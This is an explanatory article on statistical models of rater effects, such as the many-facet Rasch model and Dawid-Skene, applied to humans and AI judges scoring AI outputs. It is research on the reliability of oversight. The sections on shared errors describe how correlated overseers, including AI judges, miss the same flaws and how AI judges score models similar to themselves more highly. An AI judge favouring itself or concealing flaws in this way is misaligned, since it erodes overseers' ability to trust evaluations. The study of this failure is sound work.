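Raters score many AI outputs instead of marking them right or wrong. For example, a maintainer might score a patch from 1 to 4 for readability, with no answer key to check the score against. The score depends on the rater as well as the patch, and psychometricians call a rater's habitual influence on scores a *rater effect*.

Severity is the most studied rater effect. Eckes and Jin (2021) describe it as scoring consistently too low compared with either a group of raters or expert benchmark scores, and they call severity and its opposite, leniency, the most pervasive and damaging effect. Jin and Eckes (2022), in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, study centrality, the tendency to give scores near the middle of the scale. A maintainer who gives every patch a 2 or a 3 may have an ordinary average but makes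 the best and worst patches look alike. *Detecting Rater Effects with a Multi-Faceted Rating Scale Model* (1997) adds a dimension that runs from accuracy to randomness.

Halo occurs when a rater's general impression influences their scores on separate criteria, as when a maintainer who likes a patch's tidy layout also scores it highly for correctness. When halo is strong, scores on five criteria give little more information than a score on one. AI raters may show the same effects, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audits AI essay scorers for both severity and halo.

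### The many-facet Rasch model

The standard way to separate a rater's severity from an output's quality is a model that Linacre published in 1989. It extends the Rasch model from right-or-wrong verdicts to graded scores:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − ρ_j − τ_k

Here P_k is the chance that rater j gives output n a score of k on criterion i, so the left side is the log-odds of that score against the one just below it. The terms on the right are:

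- θ_n, the quality of the output;
- δ_i, the strictness of the criterion, meaning how hard it is to score well on it;
- ρ_j, the severity of the rater;
- τ_k, the threshold for moving up from score k−1 to score k.

In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) apply the model to people taking a test, where θ is the person's ability. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to AI-written summaries, where θ is the summary's quality.

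In the previous section, θ was the overseer's ability and b the judging difficulty. In the many-facet model, θ describes the output, the rater enters only through ρ, and neither θ nor δ measures judging difficulty. For example, tidiness gets a high δ if maintainers mark it strictly, even if they find it easy to judge. Safety under simultaneous use is harder to judge, but it gets a low δ if maintainers give nearly every patch full marks because they cannot see the faults.

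Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 4 with thresholds at −1.5, 0 and 1.5, and two raters score an output of quality 1 on a criterion of strictness 0. One rater is lenient (ρ = −1) and the other severe (ρ = 1). For the lenient rater, the log-odds of a 2 against a 1 are 1 − 0 − (−1) − (−1.5) = 3.5. The next two steps have log-odds of 2 and 0.5. For the severe rater the three figures are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. Converted into probabilities:

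| Rater | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.1% | 4.9% | 35.9% | 59.1% | 3.54 |
| Severe | 9.1% | 40.9% | 40.9% | 9.1% | 2.50 |

The raters' averages are a full point apart, even though the raters agree about the output's quality. Suppose a second output averages 3.0 from the severe rater over many criteria of the same strictness. Its quality is then about 1.8, so it is the better output, even though the lenient rater gave the first one a higher average of 3.54.

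The meaning of "severe" depends on what a high score means. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the model to ratings of hateful comments, where a higher score means more hateful, so its most severe raters are those *least* ready to call a comment hateful. The order of the thresholds is also worth checking. If the threshold for a 3 lies below the threshold for a 2, then 2 is never the most likely score, and raters are probably not using that category as the designers intended.

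Severity only shifts a rater's scores up or down. Eckes and Jin note that the common form of the model does not directly represent centrality, the tendency to score near the middle of the scale, so analysts have to look for it in the model's output. One fix is to give each rater their own thresholds. A rater with widely spaced thresholds stays in the middle of the scale, because only a very good or very bad output gets an extreme score. Myford and Wolfe, in *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement*, describe three hybrid versions of the model for studying questions that analysts cannot answer with the basic version.

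### Linking the raters

The model can separate severity from quality only if raters' assignments overlap. Suppose one team scores 200 patches and averages 3.5, while a second team scores a different 200 and averages 2.5. The second team may be stricter, or its patches may be worse. Adding 1 to the severity of everyone in the second team and 1 to the quality of all its patches leaves every predicted score unchanged, so collecting more scores this way would not show which explanation is right. The analyst can still compare patches within a batch and raters within a team.

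Overlap can be indirect. If Ana and Ben share some patches, and Ben and Chloe share others, the analyst can compare Ana with Chloe through Ben. One shared patch is enough in principle, but the comparison is then very imprecise. For the two raters in the table, with a single shared output like the one above, the standard error of the difference in their severities is about 2.1 logits, which is more than the true difference of 2. With fifty shared outputs, it falls to 0.3. If there are no shared patches, the next best option is to assign patches to raters at random, because the analyst can then reasonably assume that the batches have about the same average quality.

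*The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items* (Patz, Junker and colleagues, 2002) lists three ways exam boards check raters: sets of exam papers that experts have scored in advance, second readings by a rater who does not see the first score, and exam papers carried over from earlier years. The carried-over papers matter because raters can become more or less severe over time, as Peh and colleagues point out. An organisation that scores AI outputs could check for this drift by mixing a fixed set of old outputs into each month's work.

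Even a fully linked design measures each rater's severity only relative to the other raters. If every rater is one logit too lenient, the model overestimates the quality of every output by one logit and fits just as well. Of the three routines, only the one that uses papers with expert scores could detect this shared error.

### Inferring the truth and the raters' accuracy together

Right-or-wrong verdicts raise a similar problem when there is no answer key. Analysts can't directly count each reviewer's errors because they don't know which patches are flawed. They could work out which patches are probably flawed if they knew each reviewer's error rates, but those are also unknown. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the error rates and the correct verdicts together. They applied the method to patient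 records, where observers make mistakes and the true answer is unknown.

The model estimates how common each true category is and, for each rater, the probability of each verdict given each true category. For accept-or-reject verdicts, the probabilities needed for each rater are a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. The model assumes that raters err independently given the true category. The fitting procedure starts from a rough guess at the true categories and alternates between two steps until the estimates stabilize.

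Suppose three invented reviewers, A, B and C, judge the same 100 patches.

| Who rejected the patch | Number of patches | Majority verdict | Chance of a flaw after one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 12 | Flawed | over 99% |
| A and B | 12 | Flawed | 98% |
| A and C | 12 | Flawed | 98% |
| B and C | 4 | Flawed | 93% |
| A only | 3 | Sound | 54% |
| B only | 3 | Sound | 24% |
| C only | 3 | Sound | 24% |
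| Nobody | 51 | Sound | under 1% |

The analyst first treats the majority verdict as the truth, which labels 40 patches flawed and 60 sound. Rater A rejected 36 of the 40 flawed patches, a hit rate of 90%. Raters B and C each rejected 28, or 70%. Each rater also rejected 3 of the 60 sound patches, a false-alarm rate of 5%.

The expectation step uses those rates to recalculate the chance that each patch is flawed. The probability that a patch is flawed and only A rejects it is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0324, since A must catch the flaw and B and C must both miss it. The probability that a patch is sound and only A rejects it is 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0271, since A must raise a false alarm and B and C must both accept the patch. A patch that only A rejected therefore has a 0.0324 / (0.0324 + 0.0271), or 54%, chance of being flawed. The same calculation for the other rows gives the last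 column of the table.

The maximisation step then re-estimates the rates, counting each patch as partly flawed and partly sound. The three patches that only A rejected add 1.6 to the flawed total and 1.4 to the sound one. A's false-alarm rate falls to 3%, and the hit rates of B and C fall to 66%. With these rates, the next expectation step gives each of those three patches a 72% chance of being flawed.

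So the procedure has overturned a two-to-one majority without an answer key. It could do so because B and C each often missed flaws that the other two reviewers caught, which makes it plausible that both missed the same flaw by chance. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter give a more lopsided example, in which two of three annotators choose a category that the model rates as only 11% likely. They also explain that an annotator who gives the same mix of labels whatever the true category has no effect on the result, while one with a strong but consistent bias still supplies useful information.

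### Adding difficulty and graded scores

Dawid and Skene's model treats all flawed patches as equally hard to catch. GLAD, the 2009 model from the previous section, adds a difficulty for each item, but gives each labeller a single ability instead of separate error rates for each category. *Whose Vote Should Count More* tested it on 1,000 simulated images, half easy and half hard. Every labeller was right on the easy images, but on the hard ones good labellers were right 95% of the time and poor labellers 54%. GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of the images, compared with 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's model and 11.2% for majority voting. Dawid and Skene's model probably did worse than GLAD because the easy images make poor labellers look competent, so it gives their votes too much weight on the hard ones.

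The same paper tested GLAD on 160 photographs of smiles that online workers had labeled as genuine or social. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for majority voting.

*Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) combines the two approaches. Each rater has one ability for positive items and another for negative ones, and each item has a difficulty, a discrimination and a guessing floor. On five dentists' verdicts about decay in roughly 4,000 X-rays, the version without the floor predicted held-out verdicts best. Dawid and Skene's model predicted too many X-rays on which the dentists disagreed, and the versions with a single ability per rater also did much worse.

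In all these models, swapping the labels "flawed" and "sound" on every patch, and swapping every rater's accuracies to match, leaves the predicted verdicts unchanged. Analysts therefore can't tell from the verdicts alone whether raters are mostly right or mostly wrong, so they assume that raters do better than chance. Han and colleagues build in this assumption by ruling out systematically wrong raters, whom they consider unrealistic in ordinary crowdsourcing. That assumption may hold for a reviewer's overall record, but not for every kind of patch.

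Patz and colleagues' hierarchical rater model does roughly for graded scores what Dawid and Skene's model does for categories. It assumes that each piece of work has an "ideal rating", the score a perfectly reliable and unbiased rater would give. Each rater has a table with the probability of their giving each score for each ideal rating. A rater is severe if their most likely score is below the ideal rating, and unreliable if their scores vary widely for the same ideal rating.

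Patz and colleagues designed the hierarchical model to correct an error in how the many-facet model counts evidence. According to Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, the many-facet model treats each rater as an independent expert. If a hundred raters mark one essay, it counts their scores as a hundred independent pieces of evidence about the student's ability. Its standard error therefore shrinks towards zero as raters are added, even though the student has written only one essay. The hierarchical model counts the hundred scores as evidence about the essay, and the essay as a single piece of evidence about the student. Its standard error for the student can never be smaller than it would be if the ideal ratings were known exactly. Similarly, a hundred reviews of one patch by an AI agent can establish how good that patch is, but they provide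 little evidence about the agent's next one.

### How many raters an output needs

Generalizability theory is an older way to plan the number of raters. It splits the variation in scores into parts: real differences between outputs, differences between raters, differences between criteria, and interactions such as one rater's particular liking for one output. With outputs in place of people and criteria in place of test questions, the formula that Peh and colleagues give for reliability becomes

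V_o / (V_o + V_oc/n_c + V_or/n_r + V_e/(n_c n_r)).

V_o is the variance between outputs, V_oc and V_or are the variances from the interactions of output with criterion and with rater, and V_e is the remaining variance. n_c and n_r are the numbers of criteria and raters. The result is the share of variance in the averaged scores that comes from differences between outputs.

Suppose a pilot study estimates V_o at 0.5, V_oc at 0.2, V_or at 0.3 and V_e at 0.6, with four criteria. One rater gives a reliability of 0.50, three give 0.71 and six give 0.80. Reaching 0.90 takes 81 raters, because by then most of the error comes from having only four criteria. With eight criteria, six raters would reach 0.85.

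The formula leaves out a rater's overall severity because a strict rater who scores every output lowers all the scores equally. When different raters score different outputs, differences in severity add error when outputs are compared. If severity has a variance of 0.3 in this example, six raters give a reliability of 0.74 instead of 0.80.

The best review design also depends on what is being measured. Peh and colleagues report that a person's score on a performance test depends heavily on which tasks they get, so a dependable score needs many tasks. By the same logic, a team comparing two AI agents may learn more from one reviewer looking at 100 patches than from ten reviewers looking at the same 10.

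Reliability in this sense is a form of consistency, which Stanford AIMS Lab compares to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. If all six raters overrate the same confident outputs, the formula counts their agreement as a real difference between outputs, and reliability rises.

### When raters share an error

Passonneau and Carpenter point out that two annotators who are each right 80% of the time, and who err independently, will agree on the wrong label for 4% of items. Shared errors raise that figure. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study a closely related quantity, the share of false claims that two judges both accept. For judges with error rates p₁ and p₂ on false claims, and a correlation r between their errors, it is

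p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If the two judges each err on 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 12% of false claims, three times as many as if their errors were independent.

A larger invented example shows what this does to models without a key. Five reviewers judge 100 patches. Seventy are sound and 20 have obvious flaws, and everyone judges all of these correctly. The other ten have subtle flaws in how the program handles simultaneous users. Four reviewers accept all ten, and the fifth, who knows the subject, rejects them. Dawid and Skene's procedure gives these results:

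| | The four who accepted | The fifth reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 100% |
| Estimated accuracy | 100% | 90% |
| True false-alarm rate | 0% | 0% |
| Estimated false-alarm rate | 0% | 12.5% |

The procedure labels the ten flawed patches as sound and scores the only correct reviewer as the worst of the five. More rounds don't help, because these estimates already reproduce the observed pattern of verdicts exactly. In the earlier example, B and C missed flaws separately, so their errors showed up as disagreements with the other reviewers. Here the four reviewers always miss the same flaws, so their verdicts look the same whether they all missed a flaw or correctly accepted a sound patch.

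The other keyless models err in the same direction. GLAD would give the ten patches the wrong label and, because the vote is four to one, rate them as only somewhat hard. The many-facet model would classify the fifth reviewer as severe. The hierarchical model's ideal rating would match the other four reviewers' judgment. Generalizability theory would treat the fifth reviewer's dissent as noise. An organisation acting on any of these results might retrain or drop the one person who can see the problem.

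Researchers have recently studied how much shared error analysts can detect without labels. They studied AI models judging claims or answers, so their figures do not carry over to people, though the logical limits do. Gorbett and colleagues gave 15 open-weight models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both claims contradicts itself. When two models each accept both claims in the same pair, they must share an error, and an analyst can count such cases without knowing which claim is true.

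That count is a minimum, because two models may also both accept the false claim and reject the true one. This looks the same as a correct answer, and Gorbett and colleagues prove that an analyst cannot tell from unlabelled verdicts how often it happens without assuming something about which claims are true. On three of their datasets, 8% to 37% of what two models both accepted was false, after correcting for the models' tendency to answer "yes". The contradictions established a minimum of only 2% to 11%. The method works worst for the judges people most want, because a consistent judge rarely contradicts itself and the method cannot detect its remaining errors. On film reviews, Dawid and Skene's model underestimated the rate of shared error for most pairs of models.

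Pairing judges from different model families helped little. It lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the models' internal states. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to pick out the shared errors among claims that two models had accepted, but it did worse than a general truth detector reading the same models' internal states. They conclude that the best way to find a weak judge's shared errors is to use a stronger judge.

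Asking one AI judge the same question repeatedly adds little information. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven AI models judge each of 250 answers ten times under three different prompts. On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the repeated verdicts were so alike that ten of them carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent verdicts. A statistical model that had no answer key and assumed the verdicts were independent underestimated the judges' total error rate in all 42 settings. Adding one parameter for the correlation between verdicts greatly improved the estimates on that half of the benchmark, but this requires at least five verdicts per item. If a judge accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, even the improved model swaps its errors and successes,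 because there are no labels to distinguish them.

The problem may be growing for AI judges. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that the mistakes of leading language models became more similar as the models became more capable. It also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for those models' accuracy.

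Known answers can solve this problem, but a handful of them is not always enough. *Whose Vote Should Count More* suggests fixing the labels of items whose truth is known to improve the model's other estimates. Suppose the organisation with five reviewers tests nine of its ten subtle patches, confirms that they are flawed, and fixes those labels. Dawid and Skene's procedure still gives the tenth only about a 30% chance of being flawed. The estimated hit rate of the four reviewers who accepted it has fallen to about 69%, but the model assumes that they err independently, which makes four misses at once unlikely. The estimate changes if the analyst calculates separate hit rates for patches that affect simultaneous users. The four reviewers caught none of the flaws in the nine tested patches and the fifth caught all of them, so the estimate for the tenth now follows the fifth reviewer's rejection.

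## What existing rating data show

Most ratings of AI outputs have no answer key, but some datasets record who gave each score. Analysts can then estimate how strict each rater is and find which outputs raters disagree on. Researchers have done this for news summaries, student essays, hateful comments and mental health advice.

### Strict and lenient raters

OpenAI released human ratings from its work on training models to summarise text with human feedback. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of 639 news articles from 1 to 7 on coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 17 AI systems or settings, human writers, and a baseline that copies an article's first three sentences. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) fitted many-facet Rasch models to the 6,312 ratings that gave each rater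 a severity and individual thresholds between scores.

The first check was of raw agreement on 371 summaries that at least two people had scored. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with larger disagreements counting more; 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy, partly because raters gave so many 7s. When almost everyone uses the same score, much of the agreement is expected by chance, so kappa can be low even if raters often match. On factual accuracy, two raters gave the same score 68.5% of the time but were at least two points apart 22.6% of the time.

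Most raters had severities near zero. Raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient, and raters 4, 10 and 12 were mostly severe. Rater 10 stood out most, for both severity and a tendency to use the middle of the scale.

Adjusting for the raters changed the ranking of the systems. By raw average, the top three AI systems were, in order, T5 with 11 billion parameters, a system trained on human-written summaries of the same kind of article, and a system trained on human feedback. After the adjustment, two systems trained on human feedback ranked above every other model and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the rise of one of these two systems to harsh scoring by raters such as Rater 10, and conclude that a developer who relies on raw averages could pick the wrong system.

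That explanation is only partly convincing. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they saw, so a strict rater should have lowered every system's average by a similar amount. A simpler model with no rater terms already moved the leading human-feedback system from third place to second, so some of the change came from something other than rater severity. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a separate model to each system, and could not get estimates from a single model that included the system as a facet. Each model has its own zero point, and the new ranking depends on how those zero points are aligned. Many summaries had only one rater. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their analysis a proof of concept.

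A changed ranking also needs to be tested against chance. *LLM Judges as Raters* included a preregistered test in its audit of twelve AI models that score student essays. The audit ranked the models by their agreement with human scores, before and after correcting for severity. The correction reversed the order of 16 pairs, but the largest reversal was 0.029 on the kappa scale, and randomly relabelling the corrections often produced reversals that large. A reversal would have had to exceed about 0.107 to count as real. The audit ranked AI judges rather than the writers they scored, so it doesn't contradict Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, but it does show that adjacent ranks swap easily.

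Severity seems to depend heavily on how raters are trained and managed. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that exam companies use large pools of trained, experienced raters, among whom large rater effects are uncommon, while AI developers often hire small temporary groups. The essay audit used four sets of English essays, with each essay scored by two trained people. The two people's averages differed by only 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range, while the AI judges' averages had a spread of 15% to 33%. Although the trained raters were almost equally strict on average, they still disagreed about particular essays, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.77.

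A low score can also reflect diligence. OpenAI's instructions capped factual accuracy at 5 for any summary with even a small statement that the article did not support. A rater who checks every claim will therefore give lower scores than one who skims, and a many-facet model will treat the difference as severity and correct for it. We cannot tell from the ratings whether Rater 10 was unreasonably harsh or noticed faults that others missed.

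The same uncertainty affects comparisons between people and AI raters. *Rating the Raters* used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, ranging from mild ones about sentiment and respect to severe ones about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Seventy reference comments have more than 200 human ratings each, enough to place a single comment on the scale with some precision. The researchers fixed the scale from the human ratings and then placed nine AI raters on it, all of which flagged content more readily than the median person.

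The difference varied by question. All nine AI raters were even more willing to call a comment hate speech overall than their general severity predicted, but they were mostly less willing than predicted to say yes to the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide. After examining the largest disagreements, the researchers suggest that the AI raters read the severe questions more literally and applied the overall label more broadly. Yet a scale built from the AI ratings alone put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.916. Checking only the order would therefore have missed the different use of the severe questions. The median person is only a reference point, so the comparison can't show which group applied the questions correctly.

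The genocide question in the human ratings originally offered five graded answers, but people's use of them did not follow the intended order, and the collection's creators merged them into two. AI raters also gave disordered answers to the original five-point versions of the violence and genocide questions, even though they agreed well with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758 for violence, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement between raters therefore does not show that the steps of a scale mean what its designers intended.

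### Which items raters judge inconsistently

After a statistical model adjusts for how strict each rater and criterion is, analysts can look for items on which scores still vary. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* did this with SummEval, a public set of 1,600 summaries that 16 systems produced from 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers had scored the summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, fluency, relevance and factual consistency, meaning agreement with the facts in the article (SummEval calls this "consistency"). The researchers had 17 open-weight AI models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, score the same summaries on the same four criteria, for a total of 6,400 items. They fitted one many-facet model to the human scores and another to the AI scores.

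Each fitted model predicts an expected score for every rater on every item. The study defines an item's *residual hardness* as the average distance between the scores that raters gave and the scores the model expected:

H = average over raters of |score given − score expected|.

Suppose the model predicts that three raters will score an item 4.2, 3.8 and 4.0, and they score it 5, 2 and 4. The distances are 0.8, 1.8 and 0, so H, their mean, is 0.87. Because the predicted scores already account for each rater's severity, a strict rater whose score is as low as predicted adds nothing to H.

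The researchers warn against treating residual hardness as an intrinsic difficulty of the item, because it can reflect a poorly fitting model as well as disagreement. Their model gives each summary a single quality across all four criteria. Eight raters might all agree that a summary is well written but false, and give it 5 for coherence, fluency and relevance and 1 for factual consistency. If the criteria are equally strict, the model expects a 4 on each, so factual consistency gets a hardness of 3, an extreme value, even though the raters agree completely. In practice, hardness among human raters rose closely with local disagreement (correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 in absolute value). The link was weaker for AI judges (0.37 to 0.62), so the same hardness value may not mean the same thing for both groups.

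People and AI judges agreed moderately about which summaries were good (a rank correlation of 0.371 between their quality estimates) but hardly at all about which items were hard (0.089). Weak AI judges don't explain the gap. When the researchers compared only the three experts with the seven AI models of at least 7 billion parameters, the correlation rose to 0.688 for quality but was still only 0.092 for hardness. A single model fitted to both groups together gave a hardness correlation of 0.104.

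Noise could explain some of this gap. Each human hardness figure rests on only eight scores, or three in the experts-only check, and noise pulls any correlation towards zero. For example, if only 30% of the variation in each group's hardness figures were real, an observed correlation of 0.089 would correspond to a true one of about 0.3. That would still be weak, but 0.089 probably understates how closely the two groups' figures match.

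Averages over many items are less noisy, and they show clear differences between criteria. The study counted an item as hard for a group if its hardness was above that group's overall median.

| Criterion | Hard for AI judges | Hard for people |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 35% | 57% |
| Relevance | 42% | 43% |
| Fluency | 49% | 49% |
| Factual consistency | 75% | 51% |

Items on factual consistency were hard for AI judges 23.9 percentage points more often than for people, while items on coherence were hard for them 22.5 points less often. The researchers suggest that factual consistency requires checking each claim against the article, which is hard for AI judges, while coherence calls for an overall impression, for which people apply varying standards. In OpenAI's ratings, agreement was lowest on coherence and highest on factual accuracy, which fits the explanation for coherence. People's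 ratings also varied less on summaries made of sentences copied from the article (38.9% hard) than on newly worded ones (53.7%).

The study then tried to predict, from the text alone, which items were easy for people but hard for AI judges. About 23% of items were in this group. The predictor used the words in the article and summary, their lengths, how much the summary compressed the article, and counts of sentences, digits and negations. Given one item from the group and one from outside it, the predictor ranked the item from the group higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did best on relevance, at 72%. For factual consistency, the counts of digits, sentences and negations were among the most influential features, which would fit with AI judges struggling to verify details. This modest result concerns mismatches between people and AI, so it doesn't identify the features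 that make an output hard for people to judge.

Human and AI difficulty may match more closely when items are grouped than when they are compared one by one. *Exploring and Testing Skill-Based Behavioral Profile Annotation* (2026), a paper on labelling language data, treats human disagreement as a property of the task and argues that people and AI models can find the same broad kinds of label difficult while making mistakes on different examples. The SummEval figures point slightly in the same direction, with a correlation in hardness of 0.176 for whole summaries and 0.089 for single items.

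Measures built from residuals also depend on which other raters are in the model. *LLM Judges as Raters* estimated halo, the influence of a general impression on separate scores, from correlations among residuals. For the same human essay raters, the estimates were 0.00 to 0.26 when the model included only human scores and 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included AI judges. The hardness results were more stable when the SummEval researchers made a similar change, but they come from one dataset. The researchers say that public summarisation datasets with repeated ratings and identifiable raters are extremely limited, which makes the findings difficult to check elsewhere.

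Agreement about particular outputs can also overstate how much raters know about the person or system that produced them. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) had two experienced examiners and seven AI models score 120 essays by 30 students of Chinese. For essays on the same prompt, the examiners' scores had a reliability of 0.75 for stories and 0.85 for emails. When Song and colleagues estimated how well one examiner's score on one prompt would generalise to other prompts, reliability fell to 0.57 for stories and 0.54 for emails, because students did better on some prompts than on others. With two raters and two prompts of each type, reliability was 0.81 for the examiners and 0.71 for the AI models. Two examiners are too few to represent examiners in general, but the drop from 0.85 to 0.54 depends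 little on which examiners took part.

The scoring scale can cause inconsistency too. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI judges with small changes to their instructions, such as typing errors and extra line breaks. None met the study's standards for consistency and reliability on every criterion. On chatbot conversations, replacing a three-point scale with a five-point one raised reliability, but a seven-point scale did not consistently raise it further. Inconsistent human ratings may also come from an unsuitable scale, which is worth checking before concluding that people find an output hard to judge.

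### Error or a difference of values

Raters may disagree because some of them are wrong or because they want different things from the output. A study of psychiatrists shows that experts can disagree widely and that it can be hard to tell which of these reasons explains the disagreement.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. The messages varied in how serious the problem was and how directly the person described it. After a 90-minute training session with practice ratings, the psychiatrists rated the responses separately, without knowing which of four AI models had written each one. They scored eight criteria from 1 to 5, including the severity and likelihood of harm, empathy, correctness, and "boundaries",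 meaning how clearly the response acknowledged the AI's limits.

The pooled reliability of a single psychiatrist's scores, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in scores came from real differences between responses. Reliability ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the pooled reliability to 0.525. If other psychiatrists disagreed to the same extent, reaching 0.80 would require averaging scores from about 11 psychiatrists, or 42 for boundaries alone.

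The psychiatrists disagreed substantially about every kind of response, and somewhat more about the most dangerous ones. The average deviation among their scores was 0.602 points for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 for those that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, and 0.566 for self-harm. It was lowest, at 0.461, for responses that risked punishing behaviour related to attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but is only about 0.14 points on the five-point scale.

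Boundaries gives the best evidence of principled disagreement. Expert C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, while Expert A used 3, 4 and 5. Of the 170 responses that A gave a 4, C gave a 2 to 163. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which is worse agreement than expected from shuffling the scores at random. This negative value means that the two experts used different levels of the scale on almost every response. It does not mean that C reversed A's ordering, since C's scores were nearly constant and contained hardly any ordering.

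Interviews showed why the experts disagreed. C gave a high mark only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not from a professional, because an AI cannot know how isolated a user is or what other help is available. A was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. They disagreed about whether the reminder was necessary, though they could presumably have agreed on whether a given response contained one. Splitting this unreliable item in two would give a factual item that people can check (does the response say it is from an AI?) and an open policy question (must it say so?).

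Jafari and colleagues trace the wider pattern to three clinical frameworks. Psychiatrist A looked first for direct harm, B asked whether the person would stay engaged and seek help, and C emphasised cultural context. They argue that more training or discussion would not resolve such differences, and that an average of the three scores may match no psychiatrist's judgement. Even a panel of forty-two psychiatrists, which would give a stable average for boundaries, can produce a compromise that none of them would defend.

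This account is less convincing for the harm criteria. Whether a response makes suicide more likely is a factual question, even if nobody can answer it from the text. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgement predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance. Experts who can't foresee an outcome will disagree about it even if they share the same values. The psychiatrists' scores for the severity and likelihood of harm also correlated at 0.914, which suggests that they were scoring a general sense of risk rather than two separate things.

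The paper is also inconsistent about what the harm scores mean. In its methods section, it describes 5 as the best score on every criterion, but in its results it treats a higher harm score as more harm and cites C's average scores of 4.73 and 4.78 as evidence that C thought the responses especially dangerous. If the methods section is right, C thought the responses were nearly harmless and was not a uniformly demanding rater.

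The study had three raters, each with a different framework, so it can't separate the effect of a framework from the habits of one person. Each psychiatrist rated each response once, so the study also can't show whether they would give the same scores a month later. The interviews took place after the rating, and people asked to explain their scores may describe a more coherent philosophy than the one they applied. Jafari and colleagues present the results as an existence proof and call for replication with other experts.

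Other researchers have tried to separate error from legitimate disagreement by rule. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats logically inconsistent labels as errors and accepts differences of degree. For example, if the first response is better than the second, one annotator may label the pair "good" and "normal" while another labels it "good" and "bad". The rule is easy to apply but too narrow for cases like the psychiatrists', because B and C could rank a warm response without a disclaimer and a colder one with a disclaimer in opposite orders without either making a mistake.

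*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the further possibility that a rater had no settled view to report. It argues that some ratings express stable preferences, some express weak preferences that depend partly on how the question was asked, and some express no preference at all. It adds that the field lacks tools to tell which kind a particular rating is. Averaging ratings of the last kind would produce a number that doesn't reflect any preference.

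Repeat ratings would help to distinguish these cases. A rater who scores the same response differently a few weeks later was probably careless, uncertain or without a firm view. If the score stays the same, the researcher can show the rater a relevant fact, such as the article passage that contradicts a summary. A rater who then changes the score had made an error, while one who accepts the fact and keeps the score is applying a different standard. But *Rating the Raters* cites earlier work in which people rated comments differently when the target was a group they identified with. These raters may recognise insults that others miss, be more easily offended, or both, and no single fact would show which explanation is right.

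### From agreement to accuracy

Rating data can set an upper limit on accuracy even without an answer key. When one overseer accepts an output and another rejects it, one of them must be wrong. If two overseers disagree on 30% of items, their average error rate is therefore at least 15%. The same reasoning applies to graded scores, because two different scores for the same item can't both be correct.

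In OpenAI's ratings, two people scoring the same summary for factual accuracy gave different scores 31.5% of the time. If each summary had one correct score under the written instructions, at least about 16% of the scores were wrong. This calculation can't be applied to the boundaries criterion in the psychiatrists' study until someone decides whether a disclaimer is required.

There is no matching lower limit, because raters who agree may share an error. Comparing groups of raters doesn't remove the problem. In the SummEval study, the larger AI judges' quality estimates correlated at 0.408 with those of the full human panel and at 0.688 with those of the experts alone, so including the crowd workers evidently changed the human estimates a good deal. The good reasons to trust the experts more come from what is known about their training, not from the scores.

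A map built from such data would therefore show where overseers are inconsistent and could rule out high accuracy there, but it could not show an overseer's reliability limit. If all eight raters overlook an invented date in a fluent summary, they will all give the summary high marks, its residual hardness will be close to zero, and the map will place it among the easiest items to judge.

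## Experiments that score overseers against known answers

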